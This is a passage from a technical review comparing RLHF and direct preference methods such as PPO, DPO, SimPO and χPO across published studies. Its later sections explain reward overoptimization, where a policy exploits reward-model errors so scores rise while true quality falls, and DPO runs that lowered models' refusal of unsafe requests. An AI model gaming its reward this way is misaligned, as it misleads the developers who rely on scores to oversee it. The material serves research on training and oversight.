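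The same three changes hardly mattered in dialogue. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, basic PPO raised an independent reward model's score from 0.532 to 0.706, and adding all three changes raised it only to 0.718. Offline DPO reached 0.611. Iterative DPO, which uses fresh samples, reached 0.678, closing more than half of the gap to PPO. When GPT-4 compared responses, PPO beat offline DPO 42% to 30% and iterative DPO 36% to 28%, with the rest tied.

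The code results don't test RLHF's reward model, because the rewards came from running the programs. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On introductory problems, PPO scored 0.6 points lower than supervised fine-tuning with the 7-billion-parameter model, but 2.7 points higher at 13 billion parameters and 5.8 points higher at 34 billion.

DPO was sensitive to its training data and starting model. On a safety dataset, a model trained with DPO gave safe responses 55% of the time when the starting model had never seen similar data. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset raised this to 72%. Removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it to 96%. PPO exceeded 99% from either starting model. In their ablations of DPO, Xu and colleagues varied the data and starting model but not the learning rate or β, so tuning those as well might have narrowed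 the gap.

Tuning matters just as much within the DPO family. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight direct methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. Adding and tuning one raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points and ORPO's by 7. In the final comparison, the best and worst of the eight methods were only 5 points apart.

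The researchers also tested whether ORPO can do without a separate fine-tuning stage. In its original single-stage form, ORPO brought Llama 3.1 8B to 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, even with the best of four weights on the comparison term. When they fine-tuned the model first and then trained on the comparison term alone, it reached 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Skipping the separate stage therefore lowered the score by about nine points. That stage can be short, though. In a separate test, most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

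### Better data against a better algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed four components of one pipeline in turn. The starting model was Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks.

| Component | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | worst to best of 14 datasets, with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
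| Labels | one overall score to an average over several qualities | 60.3 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, mean of five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model size | 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Reward model data | UltraFeedback to a larger mixture | 62.2 → 61.6 |
| Prompts for PPO | adding math and code | 62.2 → 61.9 |

The choice of dataset clearly mattered most, though the 9.5-point range exaggerates its effect. Models trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, scored lowest, almost entirely because of their results on safety tests, but the data improved instruction following. Without the two Arena datasets, the range is 4.8 points, still about seven times the average difference between DPO and PPO.

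Even small decisions about data mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate ratings for several qualities. Choosing the preferred responses by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score, with no new responses, gained as much as switching from DPO to PPO did on average. Cutting a dataset of Stack Exchange answers from 500,000 pairs to about 61,000 lowered DPO's score by 1.1 points.

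PPO's average lead over DPO was only 0.7 points, but it came out ahead on all five datasets. The gap was larger on some skills. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 points higher in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. For a developer who cares about one of these skills, the difference on that skill matters more than the average.

After PPO training, the larger reward model raised the average score by only 0.6 points more than the smaller one, compared with 4.2 points more when the researchers used each model to choose the best of 16 responses. The gain from PPO was larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the larger reward model raised accuracy from 53% to 58%. Accuracy reached 62% when PPO also trained on GSM8K prompts. So a large reward model is most useful when the policy trains on the kind of problem it will be tested on.

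Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more to the quality of preference data. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on different pairings of those responses. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, scores ranged only from 33.6% to 36.5% as the rejected response varied.

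Improving the chosen response usually also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same. The two changes were of similar size on the reward model's scale, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

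They explain this mathematically for a special case in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. If β is small, DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half, so the terms from the policy's own samples average to zero, as they did for SPIN. This leaves approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a KL penalty. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

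These results may not carry over to a policy that learns only from its own samples. Pan and colleagues drew responses from several sources, including other models, so the best ones could show the policy something new. When the policy writes all the responses itself, it can already produce the chosen one, so the contrast with the rejected response may matter more.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the role of rejected responses changes during training. At successive checkpoints, they measured whether the chosen and rejected halves of DPO's gradient each moved the model toward the answers it would eventually give. The chosen responses accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the rejected responses moved the model away from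 its final answers at first but drove the change toward them later. Rejected responses may help DPO generalize, although this measurement doesn't show whether the answers improved.

Pan and colleagues emphasize response quality, while Ivison and colleagues concluded that accurate judgments matter more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. Both can be true, because a more accurate judge also puts better responses in the chosen position.

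### Changing only the loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the eight methods they compared fell into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise: their comparison losses depend only on the difference between two scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise and also push each score toward a level of its own. On Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. If the grouping were irrelevant, all four pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance of beating all four pointwise ones. The methods divided the same way with Mistral 7B.

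Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise loss is low because the gap is already 2. A pointwise loss may keep pushing the rejected score below zero, even though the order is right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this takes up capacity the model could use on pairs it still gets wrong. The division between pairwise and pointwise methods was unclear with a 3-billion-parameter model on the same data. It disappeared on Reddit summaries, where seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. They argue that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters mainly when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

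*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint from March, compares a larger set of losses. Li built OXRL, a framework that runs 51 algorithms on shared code, and used it for about 240 training runs. One experiment trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K with DPO and 19 alternative losses, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8%. No alternative was significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

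The experiment can't establish Li's conclusion that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about one percentage point. DPO's accuracy varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 2.3 points) that an alternative would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected test. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and DPOP 3.9 more, so neither passed. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training at exactly the same value in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy. The safer conclusion is that none of the alternatives has a very large advantage at this size.

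Li also put SimPO at a disadvantage by using a β of 0.1, far below the 2 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues found to work well. With that β and Li's γ of 0.5, the chosen response reaches the target margin only when its average log-probability is 5 nats per token higher than the rejected response's, ten times the gap in the earlier example. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO, it had the highest Arena-Hard score of all eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

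### A ranking that reverses with scale

OXRL's most striking result comes from repeating the comparison at four model sizes. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K's training problems. Supervised fine-tuning used correct worked solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of the model's own responses. "GRPO" in the table is a version that applies clipping to each token.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible scoring |
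|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |

SimPO is the worst method in the table at every size up to 3 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning ranks first among the offline methods at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and last at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter runs trained only LoRA weights, unlike the main runs at smaller sizes. To check whether LoRA explained the reversal, Li also used it at 3 billion parameters, where it made little difference.

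The scoring rule explains much more of the reversal. In the main columns, an answer counts only if it follows a required format, while flexible scoring also accepts correct numbers in other formats. Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters, and DPO leads. So the reversal depends a lot on how models format their answers, as Li acknowledges. SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters is more robust, because its score is about the same under both rules.

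At 3 billion parameters, whether training improved the score depends on the scoring rule. The original model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score to about 44%. The flexible score was about 43% after DPO.

The evidence at 7 billion parameters is also weak, because there is effectively only one run per method. A bug made every supervised or preference run process its data in the same order whatever the random seed, so repeated runs produced identical models. Li fixed the bug and repeated the experiments at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. At 7 billion, SimPO solved 26 more of the 1,319 problems than DPO, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

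Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, but only 0.54 apart on MATH and 0.47 apart on three tests of general reasoning. With 5,000 MATH problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH means little. On the general tests, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the original. Training had barely changed these abilities, so the choice of method could make little difference. A lead on one training task therefore may not transfer to other tests, but the methods could still differ after training on harder math or general preferences.

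Li ranks model scale far ahead of any choice of method, at about 50 points. But most of that difference existed before post-training, since the original 7-billion-parameter model already scored 56 points more than the smallest one. The study also covers one model family and measures only whether answers are correct. It doesn't measure alignment, such as whether people would prefer the trained model's responses or whether the model refuses harmful requests.

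### Reinforcement learning and fresh samples

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points in Li's experiments, the largest gain from any change of method other than dropping SimPO. But GRPO also learned from fresh, automatically checked answers and used 2.8 GPU-hours to DPO's 0.33, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Two other versions of GRPO did far worse, with GSPO reaching 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. Clipping affected most of CISPO's updates, and its score looks more like the result of a faulty setup than a fair test of the method.

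*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) controlled more of these factors. It compared 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs, starting from Google's Gemma 2B and trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. Its version of DPO learned online from new samples, as the reinforcement learning methods did. The table gives selected win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model.

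| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

The top three methods are close. With only 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so GRPO's six-point lead in summarization is weak evidence that it is better than online DPO. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a perfect model would win only about 70% of comparisons, so small differences between good methods would be hard to see.

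Xu and colleagues found that batch size and the treatment of advantages decided PPO's outcome on code. Spangher and colleagues varied PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature but not those two settings, so their middling result for PPO may understate how well it can perform. An equal search budget doesn't guarantee that the search covers the settings each algorithm depends on.

### Where the rankings agree

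Training on fresh samples does well in all four studies that include it. Xu and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, and Li each found that a reinforcement learning method beat offline DPO, and Spangher and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier evidence that the source of the responses explains much of what people attribute to the algorithm. The lead over offline DPO ranges from 0.7 points on Ivison and colleagues' broad average to more than 20 on CodeContests, the hardest programming dataset, where offline DPO solved no problems and often wrote meaningless code.

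The studies disagree most about individual algorithms. PPO ranks first in two of them but near the middle of Spangher and colleagues' full ranking. SimPO ranks last in Li's small models but near the top when tuned. IPO matches DPO almost everywhere except on helpfulness and harmlessness in Spangher and colleagues' runs. Tuning or the choice of task could explain each of these discrepancies at least as plausibly as a lasting difference between the algorithms.

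Results from small models are a poor guide to large ones. On code, PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters and much better at 34 billion. The pairwise losses did better than the alternatives only on models of 7 or 8 billion. None of these comparisons goes beyond 34 billion, so they don't show which method would work best at the size of a leading commercial model.

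### What the recipes of released models add

Developers of the largest models seldom publish full comparisons, so people often look at which methods they adopted. DPO's reputation grew in late 2023 with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2. Lambert, who worked on Tülu, argued at the time in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that these successes came from data and well-chosen settings rather than from the optimizer. Both models used the UltraFeedback dataset, and DPO needed unusually low learning rates, around 5 × 10⁻⁷. He thought the breakthrough models had used DPO largely by chance.

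Evidence against DPO from the same period had similar problems. Starling's developers, who were also working with a 7-billion-parameter model, chose online reinforcement learning after a preliminary DPO run did not significantly improve it. But their starting model had already gone through a different form of offline preference training, which may have left little for DPO to improve. Nvidia found that PPO did slightly better than DPO on its HelpSteer data, but it used a DPO learning rate about 18 times as high as the one that had worked for others.

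Later recipes often combine DPO with new preference data or reinforcement learning. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, collecting new preference data along the way. Alibaba used offline DPO followed by GRPO for Qwen2.5 (2024). The Allen Institute for AI used DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025). These models show that DPO can be part of a strong pipeline, but not how much of their performance it accounts for.

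A recipe is weaker evidence than an ablation because it has no comparison run. Developers change the data, base model and algorithm together from one release to the next, and they rarely publish failed attempts. They also choose methods for reasons other than quality, such as cost, existing code or how easily teams can work on different stages. Once a recipe succeeds, others copy it whole, so the models that use DPO aren't independent tests of it.

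In experiments at the Allen Institute, Ivison and colleagues raised Tülu 2's score from 61.0 to 62.2 by replacing DPO with PPO, and then to 62.8 by using a larger reward model. The institute still used DPO for Tülu 3's preference stage. A gain of one or two points may not justify generating new responses throughout training and keeping a large reward model running, especially when a later reinforcement learning stage will train the language model on math and code anyway.

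## Overoptimization, refusals and diversity under the simpler methods

Average benchmark scores don't show whether a simpler method avoids the failures that people associate with RLHF. In the best-known failure, the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and its answers get worse while their scores go up. DPO has this problem too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

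### How scores can rise while quality falls

Researchers call this failure overoptimization or reward hacking, and a tiny flaw in the reward model is enough to cause it. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer worth 0 about 90% of the time and a good answer worth 1 about 10% of the time. Once in a million tries it writes a strange answer that is worth 0 but gets a score of 2. The best KL-penalized policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β) and rescales:

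| β | Share of strange answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0001% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.0006% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 99.98% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The policy improves at first because the reward model scores common answers correctly. As the penalty weakens, the one scoring error comes to determine the policy's answers. Testing the reward model on a few thousand of the reference policy's answers would almost certainly miss this error.

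Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled the data for a second, proxy reward model, and they tracked the gold score while optimizing the proxy score. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

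where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

### The same pattern without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this curve in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss is zero once the margin reaches a target. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

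With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked in the first quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to this decline, as expected from its finite target, and the smallest model did worst. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than it supports this particular formula.

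DPO can fail this way because its policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, even where that reward is wrong about responses outside the dataset. In a toy problem with one comparison between two sequences, all three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

The usual training statistics don't reliably signal overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues found that, at a given model size, win rate had no clear relation to either the loss or how often the implicit reward was higher for the preferred response. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that in newer models, too, DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the training data and then dropped. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not give them the best checkpoint.

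A policy is known to be able to raise its reward by writing longer responses that are no better. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, but the win rate still rose and then fell, so length wasn't the only cause of the decline. The implicit rewards of smaller models also correlated more strongly with length than those of larger models.

Neither study ran PPO on the same data, so neither can show whether DPO overoptimizes more than two-stage RLHF. In the experiments described earlier, Tang and colleagues saw both online and offline policies overoptimize.

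### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar responses

Overoptimization happens because training treats uncertain reward estimates for unfamiliar responses as accurate. Pessimistic methods instead optimize the policy against the least favorable reward function that still fits the data. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding one term to DPO's loss can achieve this.

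Imagine an opponent who picks the reward function r. The opponent wants the policy to have as small a lead as possible over a baseline that the data cover well, such as the chosen responses, but pays a price for fitting the comparisons badly. For any r, the best policy π\* has a KL-penalized value of β log Z(x). Substituting DPO's formula for the reward gives its lead over the baseline:

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}[r(x,y)]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

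To shrink this lead, the opponent must choose a reward whose best policy makes the baseline responses likely. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses also makes them likely, so the complete loss is DPO's loss plus a fine-tuning loss.

The extra term also determines the probability of a third response, C, which DPO's loss leaves open when the data compare only A with B. If A wins the only comparison, the policy with the lowest loss is now the one that always answers A, and so never answers C.

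Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this fix can still fail, because its guarantee requires a convexity condition that language models don't meet. Their own method, χPO, strengthens the penalty by adding the χ² divergence, which is based on the average probability ratio rather than its logarithm. In practice, χPO replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with

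$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

and clips the resulting margin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL penalty lets a response become up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. With χPO the limit is of order 1 + 1/β, or 11.

In the example with the strange answer, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.05 wrote that answer almost every time. With the same scores and β, the χPO policy wrote the good answer 99.96% of the time and the strange one 0.003%. This protection depends on the strange answer being rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote it 1% of the time, the χPO policy would write it 26% of the time.

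Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. These are the win rates, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.05 and one pass, a standard setup for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO degrades much less than DPO when the penalty is weak or training is long, although it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. A developer who has already tuned DPO well may gain little from χPO.

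The guarantees for both methods assume that the developer knows, at least roughly, how likely each response was under the policy that generated the data. Often the developer doesn't. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities aren't public. Barla and colleagues avoid the assumption by splitting the data into parts and training a separate policy on each, using a small set of LoRA weights and a loss like DPO's. They give each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction for scale, and then rescale. If one policy gives an answer 40% and another gives it 1%, it counts as 1% before rescaling.

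An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback with this method beat its starting version 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO plus fine-tuning. For Mistral 7B, the win rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The method has to run every policy in the ensemble to generate text, and it doesn't produce a single checkpoint for later training stages. Its guarantee covers only problems where each response has its own adjustable probability, which excludes real language models.

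Pessimism can introduce bias of its own. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty in the rewards statistically, proves that this bias can persist no matter how many unlabeled examples the developer adds.

Offline guarantees are weaker for the equilibrium methods, which don't assume that a reward exists. Under Bradley–Terry, χPO can match any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can guarantee this for a minimax winner, which has to hold up against every rival, including rivals whose responses never appear in the data. In their worst case, some rival beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average, no matter how large the dataset is.

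### When preferred responses become less likely

Overoptimization can also make the responses that people preferred less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 nats and the rejected response's falls by 5, DPO's loss is the same as for the earlier update of +2 and −1. But the chosen response now has 14% of its old probability and the rejected one 0.7%, and the probability they lost has gone to responses outside the pair.

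Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Some of it is normal, because developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, which makes them typical of its output. The average log-ratio of such responses is roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates rose as the log-ratio fell, until overoptimization set in.

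DPO can make the preferred response less likely, and the danger depends on which responses become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train three models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

To see how this can happen, suppose a model uses a single number to represent how strongly each word expresses agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Training "No" to beat "Never" pushes the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = 1, toward agreement. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. Real models use thousands of numbers per word, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same rule determines which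 words gain at each step when training uses a single pair of one-word answers.

Gopalan and colleagues found a failure related to displacement at the exact minimum of DPO's loss, where the best response became less likely even with unlimited clean data. Displacement therefore isn't just a side effect of gradient descent.

### Refusal training that weakened refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the better one.

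DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was mostly training the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and some of the probability shifted from refusals to harmful answers. The models had written their own training data, so starting with on-policy data didn't prevent the failure.

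Their remedy is to remove pairs whose two responses look too similar to the model. They measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle h^{+},h^{-}\rangle-\lVert h^{+}\rVert^2$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. When the score is high, pushing the rejected response down tends to pull the chosen one down by more than training on it directly pushes it up. On UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores had larger drops in the probability of chosen responses. The number of edits separating two responses, an earlier suggestion, didn't predict the drops.

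Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more were kept. Adding a fine-tuning loss also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but raised them less than filtering did.

Most of the high-scoring pairs had two refusals or two harmful answers. This agrees with the safety experiment of Xu and colleagues, where DPO improved once they removed pairs in which both answers had the same safety label. PPO did well without this filtering, probably because it samples harmful answers as they become more likely, and a good reward model gives them low scores.

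### Does optimizing one reward narrow the output?

Maximizing a single reward pushes the model toward one answer, and at common settings the KL penalty preserves little variety. In the earlier example where seven of ten people preferred A, both RLHF and DPO gave A odds of about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces this to two functions that the penalty combines:

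$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

H is entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The other term favors responses that the reference policy would write. Lowering β to let the policy leave the reference behind also lowers the reward for variety. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights. If the entropy has weight α and the reference term keeps weight β, the best policy is proportional to

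$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds in the example return to 7 to 3, even though the pull toward the reference is still weak.

Measurements partly support the argument. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that diversity fell at each step as a base model went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Kirk and colleagues also found in 2023 that post-training reduces diversity.

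However, the loss function isn't the only cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three kinds of training. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of its diversity during DPO. DPO even made Think's answers slightly more varied on three math and code tasks. Think's final reinforcement learning stage increased variety in meaning on most tasks but made the wording more uniform, so whether a stage reduces diversity also depends on how one measures it. Both studies used verifiable rewards in the last stage, so they don't show whether RLHF with a learned reward model narrows outputs more than DPO does.

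Equilibrium methods have a theoretical advantage only when no response beats all the others. Even then, they can give some responses zero probability. Liu and colleagues, in their work on Condorcet cycles, give an example with four responses, none of which loses to all the others. The only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero. This result applies to exact equilibria, and a trained language model might behave differently.

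Once a model has lost variety, training on human examples may not bring it back. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes attempts to restore variety with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, using teachers' writing as the preferred responses. Most produced little improvement. Fine-tuning on essay feedback did broaden the kinds of comments the model made, but its vocabulary became more repetitive. It also overused questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the teachers'.

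### What a separate reward model offers for oversight

A developer can test a separate reward model before using it, correct its mistakes, and reuse it to rank samples or train another policy. The same is true of the preference model in NLHF. Anyone with access to the policy and the reference model can also compute DPO's implicit reward for a given response, but correcting that reward means retraining the policy, which may change its behavior elsewhere.

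Testing an implicit reward is also a poor way to check the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that the test results were only weakly related to win rates, and in the earlier experiment on routes through networks, a policy that never wrote a valid route still had a nearly perfect implicit reward.

A separate reward model has exploitable errors of its own, and developers' usual tests can miss them. In the table at the start of this section, the scores were correct for all but one in a million of the reference policy's answers, and training still led the policy to the exception. The main advantage of a separate reward model is that once someone notices the strange answers, the developer can add comparisons that include them, refit the reward model and train again. With either method, people or an independent judge have to read new responses from the trained policy, because neither a rising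 reward nor a falling DPO loss shows that the answers are improving.

Comparisons of methods on the same data provide less evidence about safety than about general quality. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better on safe responses, while Ivison and colleagues found that DPO did better on truthfulness. PPO used both a reward model and fresh samples in these comparisons, so they don't show which caused the differences. Among the newer studies, Gorbatovski and colleagues and Spangher and colleagues report overall win rates, and Li reports accuracy. These measures can't show whether one method makes a model more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) or less likely to refuse a harmful request.
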